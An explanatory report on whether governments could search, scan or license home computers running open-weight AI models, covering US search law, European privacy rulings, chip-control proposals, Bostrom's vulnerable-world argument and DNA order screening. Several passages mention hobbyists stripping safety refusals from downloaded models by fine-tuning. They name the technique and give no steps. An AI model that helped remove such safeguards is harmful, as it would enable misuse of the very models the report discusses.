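In the United States, police almost always need a warrant to search a computer in someone's home. A judge can issue one only if there is probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Owning a lawful model isn't a crime, so it cannot by itself justify a search. Police can more easily get records that companies hold about a person, though the Supreme Court restricted that access in June 2026. European human-rights law depends less on warrants and more on whether an intrusion is proportionate. No court seems to have ruled on scanning home computers for AI models. The closest comparison is the EU's long dispute over scanning private messages.

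### What police need before they search a home

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. Fallon (2026), a lawyer at the firm Robinson+Cole, explains that the government generally needs a warrant before it searches people, their homes or their belongings. A warrant requires probable cause, which is more than a hunch but much less than proof, and it must describe the place police will search and the things they are looking for.

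A hobbyist who removes Qwen's refusals and posts the results gives police no grounds for a warrant, because neither act is a crime in the United States. Offering a friend money to help poison a colleague is a crime, and if the hobbyist did that, any saved prompts could be evidence of it.

The owner of the computer doesn't have to be a suspect. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that police may search an innocent person's premises if they have probable cause to think the premises contain evidence of someone else's crime. A hobbyist who privately shared a modified model with an attacker could therefore face a search without having broken any law.

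Investigators usually copy the whole disk and look through it later, so a computer search can expose far more than the evidence they came for. Judges try to limit the search to evidence of the crime named in the warrant. In *United States v. Carey* (1999), a detective looking for evidence of drug dealing found a sexual image of a child and went on opening picture files to find more. The Tenth Circuit excluded the later pictures from evidence because he should have stopped and applied for a second warrant.

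Police can search without a warrant with the owner's consent or in some emergencies. Even with a warrant, they may be unable to read an encrypted disk. American courts disagree about whether the right against self-incrimination lets a suspect refuse to give up a password. In Britain, police can serve a formal notice demanding the password, and refusing can lead to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

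### If possession became a crime

If possessing a model were banned, a download record could show that someone had committed the offence, and a judge could issue a search warrant with little other evidence. Courts already issue warrants this way in cases involving sexual images of children, where a download traced to a home's internet address can be enough to justify searching the home.

In the earlier invented example of a ban, about 5,000 people who mean no harm and six who do would download the model anyway. Police with complete logs might have probable cause to search all of their homes, but fewer than one search in 800 would reach someone planning harm. Police would not have enough officers for that many searches, so they would have to choose whom to search, and they could choose for reasons unrelated to the danger.

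Searches would be harder to justify for people who downloaded the model before the ban, since the download was legal at the time. Police would have to argue that the file was probably still on the computer. With illegal images, judges have accepted that argument months after a download because people tend to keep files and investigators can often recover deleted ones. The argument is weaker for models because users replace their files more often. If a court decided that people have a free-speech right to keep weights at home, possession would no longer be an offence, and police would lose it as grounds for a search.

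### Heat and electricity

In 1992 federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis under high-powered lamps in his Oregon home. From a car across the street, they pointed a heat camera at the house and saw that the garage roof was unusually warm. They used the image, along with tips and his electricity bills, to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that taking the heat image was itself a search. The agents had used a device "not in general public use" to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering it.

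Police therefore need a warrant before they point a heat camera or a radio antenna at a house to find out whether a graphics card is busy. The phrase about public use may weaken this rule, because anyone can now buy a heat camera that plugs into a phone. But the Court also stressed that every detail of a home is private, and it seems unlikely to give up that protection because heat cameras have become cheap.

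The Seventh Circuit extended *Kyllo* to electricity meters in 2018. Naperville, Illinois, which runs its own electricity utility, had installed smart meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. The judges held that collecting the readings was a search because they can reveal what people do indoors. They found the search reasonable, though, because the city wanted the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. They warned that their conclusion might change if police had easy access to the readings or if the city took them more often.

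The ruling therefore doesn't support a police program that looks through meter data for people running AI. It also binds federal courts in only three states, and most Americans buy electricity from private companies, which the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict. In 2011 another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, let investigators obtain a suspect's electricity records from the power company without a warrant.

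State law can be stricter. For about a decade, Sacramento's public utility searched customers' electricity readings for signs that they were growing cannabis and gave police tips about tens of thousands of homes. In 2025 a California court ruled that this bulk sharing violated a state privacy law. A similar search for graphics cards would probably work less well, because a card uses less power than a room full of grow lamps.

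### Records that companies hold

Under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine comes from two 1970s Supreme Court cases which, as the trade association CCIA explains, let police obtain bank records and lists of dialled phone numbers without a warrant. Investigators can often get such records with a subpoena, a legal demand that usually doesn't need a judge's approval. A grand jury can issue one just to check that nobody is breaking the law.

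In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to 127 days of a suspect's location records held by phone companies. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the data first covered 19 devices, then nine, and Google finally gave police the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. Fritze (2026) reports in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* that agents then got warrants to search for physical evidence and found demand notes in Chatrie's bedroom and nearly $100,000 in cash.

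The Court held, by six votes to three, that getting even two hours of location data is a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because location data is exceptionally revealing and because phone users don't really "share" it in the sense of wanting Google to look at it. The Court didn't decide whether this warrant was valid. Even if it wasn't, Chatrie's conviction will probably stand, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026).

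Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, derive a test from the Court's reasons that considers how sensitive the data is and whether the person handed it over so that the company could use it. Under that test, the purchase of a graphics card probably stays unprotected, because it reveals little and a shop has to know what it is selling. A download log is harder to classify. Hugging Face needs to know which file to send, much as a phone company needs to know which number to connect. But a long list of someone's models could reveal an interest in erotic role-play or a medical condition, which makes it more like a browsing history.

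In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito criticised the majority's reasoning, warning that it could eventually protect a person's Amazon purchases and Google searches. He thought that such records fall within the third-party doctrine for now. Lower courts already disagree about Google searches. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2025 that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google search records, according to Robinson+Cole, while Colorado's Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in search records in 2023.

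| What investigators want | What they probably need | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Files on a home computer | Warrant | Whether a suspect must give up the password |
| Heat image of a home | Warrant | Whether cheap heat cameras weaken *Kyllo* |
| Smart-meter readings | Warrant is safest | Whether *Naperville* applies to police requests to private utilities |
| Ordinary electricity bills | Subpoena, unless state law requires more | Whether *Chatrie* changes this |
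| Record of buying a graphics card | Subpoena | Whether a full purchase history has more protection |
| One person's model downloads | Subpoena or court order | Whether *Chatrie* requires a warrant |
| Everyone who downloaded one model | Warrant is safest | Whether any warrant can be specific enough |
| Data on sale from a broker | Nothing but the price | Whether *Chatrie* ends this practice |

A request for the names of everyone who downloaded a particular model is a reverse search, like the one in *Chatrie*, because police start with a group and look for a suspect. If someone used GLM-5.3 to break into a hospital's computers, investigators might ask Hugging Face who had downloaded the model. Almost everyone on the list would be innocent. A warrant for the list would nearly always fail if courts require probable cause for each person, but it might succeed if they require only that the list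 is likely to contain useful evidence.

Free-speech law could give some extra protection. In 2007 a federal magistrate judge in Wisconsin refused to let prosecutors make Amazon identify people who had bought used books from a man under investigation, because that would let the government look into what innocent people read. People who download a model might rely on that decision if a court accepted that weights are speech.

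None of these record searches could retrieve the prompts someone typed into a local model. Laperruque and Ringrose mention reverse searches for AI prompts, in which police ask a company who typed certain words, but these work only if a company has the prompts. Google has similarly prevented searches like the one in *Chatrie* by keeping location histories on users' own devices. To get prompts typed into a local model, police have to search the computer itself, which usually requires a warrant.

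### Inspections without suspicion

Regulators inspect restaurants and mines without suspecting anyone of a crime, and a government might try to supervise AI the same way. For homes, the starting point is *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), in which a San Francisco tenant had refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one, but said the city could get it without evidence about that particular flat if it had reasonable standards for inspecting the area, such as the age of the buildings.

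Businesses in industries with a long history of close regulation have less protection from searches. Inspectors may enter without a warrant if the inspections serve a substantial public interest and are necessary to it, and if the law limits when inspectors may come and what they may look at. In 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. It refused to add hotels. AI has no comparable history of regulation, though Congress could start one by licensing data centres. At first, inspectors would probably have to get warrants or give the operator a chance to challenge the inspection before a neutral official.

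A licence could extend inspections to some homes. Federal agents can check the stock and records of a licensed gun dealer once a year without a warrant, even if the dealer works from home. The same law covers licensed collectors of historic guns, who are private hobbyists, but lets them take their guns and records to a government office instead. A licence for people who own many AI chips could copy that arrangement. Counting chips at an office would reveal much less about a person than reading their disk at home.

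A licensing scheme that requires inspections would be easiest to defend if it covered only the few people near MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s. If everyone with a gaming card needed a licence, millions of people would have to accept inspections to use an ordinary household product. A judge would probably see that as a way around the Fourth Amendment. Inspectors also can't use a safety check as a pretext for a criminal search. Once their main aim is to find evidence of a crime, they need an ordinary criminal warrant.

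### Could Congress require scanning?

Congress could instead order Microsoft and Apple to build scanning software into their operating systems and report banned models. Courts generally treat a private company as the government's agent when the law compels it to search, so the Fourth Amendment would apply. The software would search every computer, even though none of the owners was under suspicion. The Supreme Court has allowed police to stop every driver at a checkpoint to catch drunk drivers, but in 2000 it rejected roadblocks whose main purpose was to find drugs, because that was ordinary crime control.

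The government's best argument would come from another drug case, decided in 2005. The Court held that walking a trained dog around a car during a lawful traffic stop isn't a search, because the dog reacts only to something nobody may lawfully have. By the same reasoning, a scanner that reported only banned models might not be a search either.

That argument fails as long as the models are legal. Scanners that recognise altered copies also make mistakes, so they would report some lawful files. And in 2013 the Court ruled that police need a warrant to bring a drug dog to a front door, partly because homes have special protection. A compulsory scan would therefore probably be unconstitutional. The Fourth Amendment would not stop a company from choosing to scan its customers' computers, because it restricts only the government and those acting for it.

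### Article 8 and the Podchasov case

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. It binds 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. A government may interfere with these rights if its law clearly allows the interference and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as preventing crime. The European Court of Human Rights doesn't always require a warrant. In house search cases, it also considers how strong the suspicion was, how much the police could take and whether a judge could review the search afterwards.

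The court's closest case is *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. The messages were end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and recipient could read them. Telegram refused, saying it couldn't help without weakening the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, who used Telegram but was not one of the six, complained that the order threatened his privacy too. The court unanimously agreed and held that Russia couldn't justify weakening every user's security to read a few people's messages.

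A law that made every computer report its owner's models would have the same weakness. It would also put software on every machine that a hacker or a later government could misuse. But *Podchasov* concerned messages and a Russian law with few safeguards against abuse. In 2021 the same court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk for national security, provided they have independent approval and strong supervision. A government that feared a biological attack would cite that ruling, but it would have to explain why it needed to inspect private files as well as messages crossing a network.

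Germany protects computers more directly. In 2008 its Constitutional Court struck down a state law that let intelligence officers secretly break into people's computers. The court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems, and allowed secret access only with a judge's approval and concrete signs of danger to something as important as human life. A tip that a particular person was designing a virus could meet that standard, but the presence of an open-weight model alone could not.

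### The EU dispute over scanning messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". Its most disputed part was the "detection order". Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that a court or independent authority could order a messaging service to search for up to 24 months for abuse images, or up to 12 months for adults grooming children. The orders could cover encrypted services, which can't read messages in transit and so would in practice have had to scan them on the user's own device.

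The European Parliament rejected that in 2023 and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from the orders. The member states argued until October 2025, when Denmark, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed dropping compulsory orders. It wanted instead to make permanent a temporary rule that allowed companies to scan voluntarily.

That temporary rule expired in April 2026, and the Parliament was divided over reviving it. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the revival and 276 voted against rejecting it, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*. The rejection failed because it needed an absolute majority of 360. But the Parliament did exclude any content to which end-to-end encryption has been, is being or will be applied. Because this includes content that will be encrypted, it rules out scanning a message on the device before the app encrypts it. The member states accepted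 the change, and the new rule lasts until April 2028.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) describes even voluntary scanning as an interference with the privacy of all users, including those who have done nothing wrong. Such scanning therefore needs a legal basis and must be proportionate. The rule suspends two of the directive's privacy provisions, which cover communications and their traffic data. It doesn't suspend the provision that generally requires companies to get a user's consent before reading information stored on that person's device. A company therefore couldn't use the rule to look for model files on a home computer.

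The EU had still not settled the permanent law in early December 2026. The Parliament wanted to allow searches only of particular users and only with a judge's permission, but the Commission and the member states disagreed (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). In late November, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Days later, a leaked proposal from Ireland, which now chairs the member states' side, put that in doubt. The German bar association warned that the proposal would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, which might let companies scan devices again (*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). More than 600 scientists signed a letter opposing the plans.

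Supporters think the delay does harm. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" unless negotiators agree quickly (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Negotiators were due to meet again on 8 December. If they failed to agree, the temporary rule, which protects encrypted messages, would stay in force until 2028.

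Scanning home computers for AI models would be harder to justify than any version of the proposed EU law on scanning for child abuse images. Those images are illegal throughout the EU, whereas most open-weight models are legal. The scan would also have to cover files that people never send to anyone. The EU has failed for more than four years to agree on compulsory scanning for abuse images, so it is unlikely to require scanning for language models soon. A judge-approved order aimed at one suspect's device would have a much better chance, and police in most European countries can already get something close to that.

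## What do civil-liberties critics fear, and how do supporters of controls reply?

A control on home AI could survive every court challenge and still be a bad idea. Critics worry mainly about which companies and officials would gain power, and what they might do with it years later. Supporters reply that most serious proposals regulate factories and data centres, not homes, so much of the argument is about whether the rules would later extend to homes.

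### A private tool for thought

When someone asks ChatGPT about a divorce or a lump, OpenAI receives the question. In *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), calls privacy a vital advantage of local models. He thinks people may want a model to search their emails and photos without uploading them, whatever a company promises about storage. He also worries about governments, and cites a security centre's advice that the US government should work with AI companies to share suspicious patterns of user behaviour.

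The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which supports dissidents under authoritarian governments, sees the state as the main threat. In its newsletter, *AI for Individual Rights*, HRF welcomed Meta's Muse Glimmer because a dissident can run it without exposing anything to a state-controlled company. The same issue recommends a beginner's video on running models at home.

Supporters of controls can answer that privacy doesn't always require having the weights. HRF itself describes Tinfoil, a company that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers and says it can't read users' encrypted prompts. A service like that could still withdraw a dangerous model. But HRF warns that this privacy depends on the security of Tinfoil's hardware, and that using the service isn't the same as running a model on one's own machine.

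Stanley concedes that few people may ever run their own models. Anyone can set up an email server, but most people use Gmail or another big service because it's easier. He still values the option as an "escape valve". It could protect even people who never use it, since a company has more reason to respect its customers' privacy if they can leave.

*Beyond the Binary* argues that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown how to achieve it safely. One could make the same criticism of Stanley's essay, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of local models against their misuse.

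### Who can cut off access

In a second essay, *Open vs. Closed* (2025), Stanley argues that open models make it harder for one company or country to dominate the technology. They also let outsiders find and undo a developer's censorship. DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, so the search company Perplexity fine-tuned a version that would discuss them, which no outsider could have tried with a closed model.

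Perplexity removed censorship with essentially the same method hobbyists use to remove safety refusals, so a rule that allows people to change weights can't easily permit one and prevent the other. Stanley adds that censorship is harder to undo if the developer left the material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* kept dangerous biology out of its models the same way. A government that required developers to filter out material on viruses would be asking them to perfect a technique that can also be used to censor history.

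Governments can also cut people off from AI models. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. People with a downloaded model would have kept it. The signers of the 2026 industry letter meant roughly this when they warned about single points of failure.

Supporters of controls reply that open weights have their own single points of failure. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander notes that the future of open weights depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to spend billions on models they give away, while the Chinese government grows more sceptical. China's draft export rules support his point. Home users can keep the models they already have, but they still depend on others for new ones.

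### Enforcement against dissidents and foreigners

HRF's newsletter gives examples of how governments use surveillance. A Chinese police database, apparently built for officials in the city of Zhangjiakou, held nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners and others, including journalists who had never been there. Hong Kong is reportedly considering facial recognition for drones that catch people smoking on construction sites, and HRF fears that police would use the drones to identify protesters.

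Both cases suggest how a system built for one purpose could be used for another, though neither involves a control on AI models. American proposals carry a milder version of this risk. Under Senator Hawley's bill, an immigrant could be deported after a conviction for which a citizen would be fined. Police choosing which homes to search under a possession ban could start with people they already disliked.

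This is a good argument against possession bans and device scanning. It is weaker against rules for chip factories, because inspecting a factory gives no one a reason to enter someone's home.

### What Plan A would regulate

Alexander wrote his essay to defend one such set of rules, Plan A. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in mid-2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each needs to know where the other's AI chips are, so that neither has to trust the other. The main rules are these:

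- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Large buyers such as Google do the same, and need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres register and prove that they are secure against hackers. Their chips eventually carry software that lets either government stop them.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run.

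Plan A would also ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search for old ones. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom but doubts it would change much, since the latest open models cost over $100 million to train and few companies would give away one that cost $10 billion.

The plan would ban open weights and instead require companies to publish their research, so that any firm with enough chips could build a comparable model. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce about ten strong companies in three to six countries by 2035. That would help people who fear dependence on one company, but not those who want privacy from all of them. Alexander is less confident and points out that a government could ban open weights without requiring companies to publish their research.

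### Why chips might not be like drugs

A regulation can do harm directly or through its enforcement. Alexander gives the example of the ban on cocaine. Its direct effect is that people who enjoy cocaine can't get it, and its indirect effects include no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug cartels.

He guesses that the rules would directly raise chip prices by a few percent, which would be hardly noticeable because the cost of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. He expects few indirect effects, because chip rules would resemble the American rules for prescription drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. Doctors and patients put up with a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but the rules haven't produced a police state. AI chips should be easier to regulate than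 drugs, since fewer and larger companies make them.

Controlling AI chips seems to differ from controlling cocaine mostly because of who the buyers are. Millions of people want cocaine, it fits in a pocket, and buyers and sellers both hide the sale, so police have to search cars and homes. An H100 costs about $40,000, according to Alexander, and the typical buyer is a company with an address and an accounts department.

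But the prescription-drug rules also apply to individuals. As Alexander mentions, pharmacists enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, and having the pills without a prescription is a crime. His comparison therefore works as long as individuals don't want the regulated product. If ordinary people came to want the chips, regulating them the same way would create a record of who owns them.

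Alexander also accuses critics of ignoring the surveillance they already live under. In January 2026 the Trump administration made AI chipmakers verify their customers' identities and get independent tests of their chips' performance, and hardly anyone objected. He adds that OpenAI banned the account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided not to.

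One reader replied that existing surveillance is also bad and doesn't justify adding more. The OpenAI story also supports Stanley's argument, because someone who doesn't want a company's staff discussing their private conversations has good reason to use a local model. A supporter of controls would answer that if the killer had used one, nobody could have raised the alarm, although in this case the staff's noticing didn't save anyone.

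### Trusting governments with the switch

Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who once worked for the British government, thinks Plan A would give the state what it needs for "deep repression and control". He argues that governments have caused more of history's horrors than companies have, and that the plan's checks are meant to catch countries cheating on the deal, not officials abusing their power. The AI Futures Project, which quotes him in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, replies that the US government can already see into data centres, take over a company's production under the Defense Production Act, or block a model with export controls. It adds that Plan A would let the public and other countries see what the US government sees.

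That answer is stronger on AI development than on users' privacy. When a government has to demand access, the company can refuse, sue or tell a newspaper. Permanent monitoring equipment removes the need for a demand. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objects that such equipment would make it technically trivial to read almost anything people ask an AI.

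Plan A promises that some services will keep no records of users' requests. But the critic says it caps the computing power for fully private consumer use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, one-millionth of the 100 billion cap for services without that promise. The critic adds that the plan has elaborate ways to keep the two countries in the deal but almost none to make either keep its promise of privacy.

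One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be even worse under three of the alternatives the group considered, partly because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI. The author thought only "Plan S", which would shut down large-scale AI research, could seriously claim to be less frightening. The author also said Plan A would still work without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. That is a large concession for home users, since it suggests the ban isn't essential. Another commenter doubted that any safeguard would survive, because the governments and companies that carry out a plan can always choose the version that gives them more power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the scenario has America make "only good choices", so it can't show what a bad government would do with the same equipment.

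### From data centres to laptops

Alec Muffett, a British security engineer known for his work on encryption, expects governments to turn to home users next. In a very short post, *Hobbyists running AI foundation models at home will be the next frontier*, he writes that civil-society groups will have to decide whether they support general-purpose computing or fear what people might do with clever software.

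Britain has already partly done this by making it an offence to possess tools made for creating sexual images of children. Elsewhere, AI laws still apply almost entirely to companies. Alexander thinks a ban on open-weight models is as likely to result from children making fake nudes of their classmates as from fear of a dangerous hacking model. If he and Muffett are right, the first rules to affect home users may have little to do with chips or superintelligence.

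Chip rules could take longer to affect home users. Alexander says nobody would take away a current laptop or phone. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, and nobody could do that secretly. But Alexander concedes that this would change if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double. At current growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, though an economic boom driven by AI could bring it forward. Governments might then tax or cap consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI.

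The 5–10% estimate is for training a leading model of the day. The computing power needed to train a model of fixed ability falls to a third each year, according to an estimate MIRI's researchers use. After five years at that rate, the share of devices needed would fall from 5–10% to 0.02–0.04%, which is still more than a million devices if the world has seven billion. Plan A would slow the fall by banning the most dangerous research, but it would publish the rest, including any new ways to train with less hardware.

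Many of Alexander's readers minded the redesigned chips more than the tax. One had built a home computer from cheap, old server parts and feared having to register the next one. This reader would accept rules only for machines too powerful to run from an ordinary American socket, and wanted the limit to rise as technology improved. A standard 15-amp circuit at 120 volts supplies 1,800 watts, enough for three RTX 5090 cards with nothing else running, or about 1.3 H100s by the earlier conversion. That limit would be workable today, but chips do more computation per watt each year, so the same socket would power an ever more capable machine. Someone who believes that a particular level of ability is dangerous couldn't accept a limit that allows more ability each year.

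Other readers doubted that anyone could make a chip that plays games but can't train AI, since both jobs are mostly multiplying and adding. The writer Cory Doctorow made a similar argument about copyright in 2011. He said nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes, and that attempts to build one result in a computer with spyware on it.

Alexander's defenders replied that a chip only has to be bad at training, not incapable of it, and that specialised AI chips already differ a good deal from gaming cards. As for where to draw the line, regulators set arbitrary limits all the time. The US food regulator, for example, allows an average of three rodent hairs per 100 grams of apple butter but objects to four.

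A sceptic replied that nobody wants extra hair in apple butter, but chipmakers would sell the most powerful chip they could just below the limit. That chip would then become the cheapest legal way to train AI, and regulators would have to lower the limit again. Companies do design chips this way, as Nvidia did with its slightly slower RTX 4090 for China.

Some readers had little patience with these complaints and asked why a few hobbyists' preferences should count against human survival. That reply is fair from someone who thinks the danger is real and the rules would work. Alexander makes a different claim in his title, that the rules wouldn't amount to a surveillance state, but a chip that checks what its owner runs is at least a small exception.

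### Does a halt require serious violations of civil liberties?

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence disagree among themselves about this. A discussion on LessWrong began with the claim that within decades someone will be able to train a superintelligence on a laptop unless governments adopt measures far more invasive than those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

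One participant rejected the claim and thought that with determined restraint it would take more than 100 years. Governments could halt the development of faster chips and research into cheaper training, and use the time to develop hardware that blocks dangerous programs without reporting on its owner. In the meantime, they could require AI chips that cost more than $1,000 to run only "signed" code, meaning programs with an approved digital signature. iPhones and game consoles already work much like this, and most owners don't mind.

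Others answered that no law makes people buy a console, and that anyone who dislikes the restriction can buy an ordinary computer. An RTX 5090 costs well over $1,000, so the rule would cover the cards that hobbyists use to run models. The rule would stop nothing if owners could sign their own programs, but if an authority had to approve each one, a hobbyist would need permission to run even a ten-line experiment.

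They also disagreed about the nuclear comparison. The first participant said that international controls had discouraged research into cheaper nuclear weapons. A critic replied that scientists may freely study and publish on lasers that could one day make uranium enrichment much easier, and that officials step in only when somebody starts building an enrichment system. AI research may lack such a late, visible stage, because a small experiment can reveal a better way to train models. Another critic estimated that people would be able to train today's leading models on modest hardware in 10 to 15 years.

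The optimist conceded that governments would have to suppress at least some research or publication, and that a sudden breakthrough in efficiency might justify giving up substantial civil liberties. But the optimist was about 85% confident that stopping large industrial investment would be enough, partly because a halt would only happen in a world where people already looked down on such research. So the two sides disagree less about liberty than about how much a few clever people with small computers can achieve. If they can achieve a lot, even a halt aimed at big companies would eventually have to restrict individuals too.

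### Bostrom's vulnerable world

All of this assumes that governments can choose how much to intrude. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a world where they couldn't. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

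Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had instead needed only glass, metal and a battery. A student could have built one, and he thinks many cities would have been destroyed. Even if a government had banned glass, it would have struggled to find it all.

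The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Technology may at some point let an individual or small group cause mass destruction cheaply.
2. Among millions of people with that ability, a few would use it, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. Ordinary policing can't reliably stop every such person in advance.
4. If technology keeps advancing, devastation is therefore extremely likely unless governments become able to stop nearly everyone, which takes constant surveillance.

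A simple formula shows why ordinary good policing wouldn't be enough:

successful attacks per year = people able × share who try each year × share police miss

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people could do it and one in 100,000 of them tries each year, which makes ten attempts a year. If police stop 90% of the attempts, one still gets through each year. To reduce that to one a century, they would have to stop 99.9%. The imaginary detector described earlier caught 90% of offenders but also flagged about a thousand innocent people.

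Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while computers monitor the feeds for signs of danger. He calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable in this way, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. He also argues that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

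In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. An open-weight model that could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus would come close to fulfilling Bostrom's first premise.

Critics can accept Bostrom's argument that surveillance could be worth a great deal and still oppose it, because the argument doesn't show that the people in charge would stay trustworthy for as long as the danger lasted. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a lasting worldwide totalitarian state would itself be a catastrophe, and that fear of other disasters could help to bring one about. A system that watched everyone would give such a state the means of control it needed. Heavy policing might also radicalise some people, creating more of the threats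 the system was meant to find.

Today's evidence doesn't support the first premise. In the wet-lab trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage at finishing the core tasks, even in a stocked laboratory. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is also very high. An event must kill at least 15% of the world's people, about 1.2 billion, or halve the world economy for more than a decade. The pandemic in Greenblatt's estimate would cause about a fortieth of that death toll. Repeated attacks could together reach the threshold, but Greenblatt thought even one was unlikely in any given year.

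The second premise is better supported. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. The third is doubtful for biology, because an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as advice, and suppliers can check who is buying. Bostrom himself suggests vetting the staff of some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Krier, who prefers trial and error to grand plans, makes an exception for biosecurity.

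Supporters of early controls can still object to waiting for better evidence. Bostrom warns that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the technology is invented. Alexander hopes that misuse will grow gradually enough to give warning, but that doesn't help if the first clear sign is the disaster. However, the same reasoning would justify watching everyone because of any technology that might one day be dangerous, without setting any point at which a government would have to stop.

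## What would reduce the harm without monitoring individuals?

A government can also place controls at the points where a person using a model's answers has to make something physical or break into somebody else's computer. A person who learns from a local model how to make a virus still needs DNA and cells, and a hacker still needs a way into the target. These controls fall mainly on DNA suppliers and on the companies that make or run software, and they apply whichever model the person used. They do little about sexual images of children or fake nudes, because a home computer can produce those images by itself.

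### How DNA suppliers check orders

Biologists often buy DNA made to order. They send a company a sequence of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, and the company makes and ships the molecule. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how suppliers such as his own company screen these orders. They compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the planned use before deciding whether to fill the order.

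Even someone working alone with a local model has to deal with a company at this point, a step the wet-lab trial didn't include.

Many DNA suppliers have agreed to a common screening protocol, but Gammack calls the arrangement largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers. Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in-house, so no supplier sees the sequence unless the machine requires outside approval first.

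### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers checked sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Apart from limited offline use, the new machines must not run any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised. A researcher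 who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

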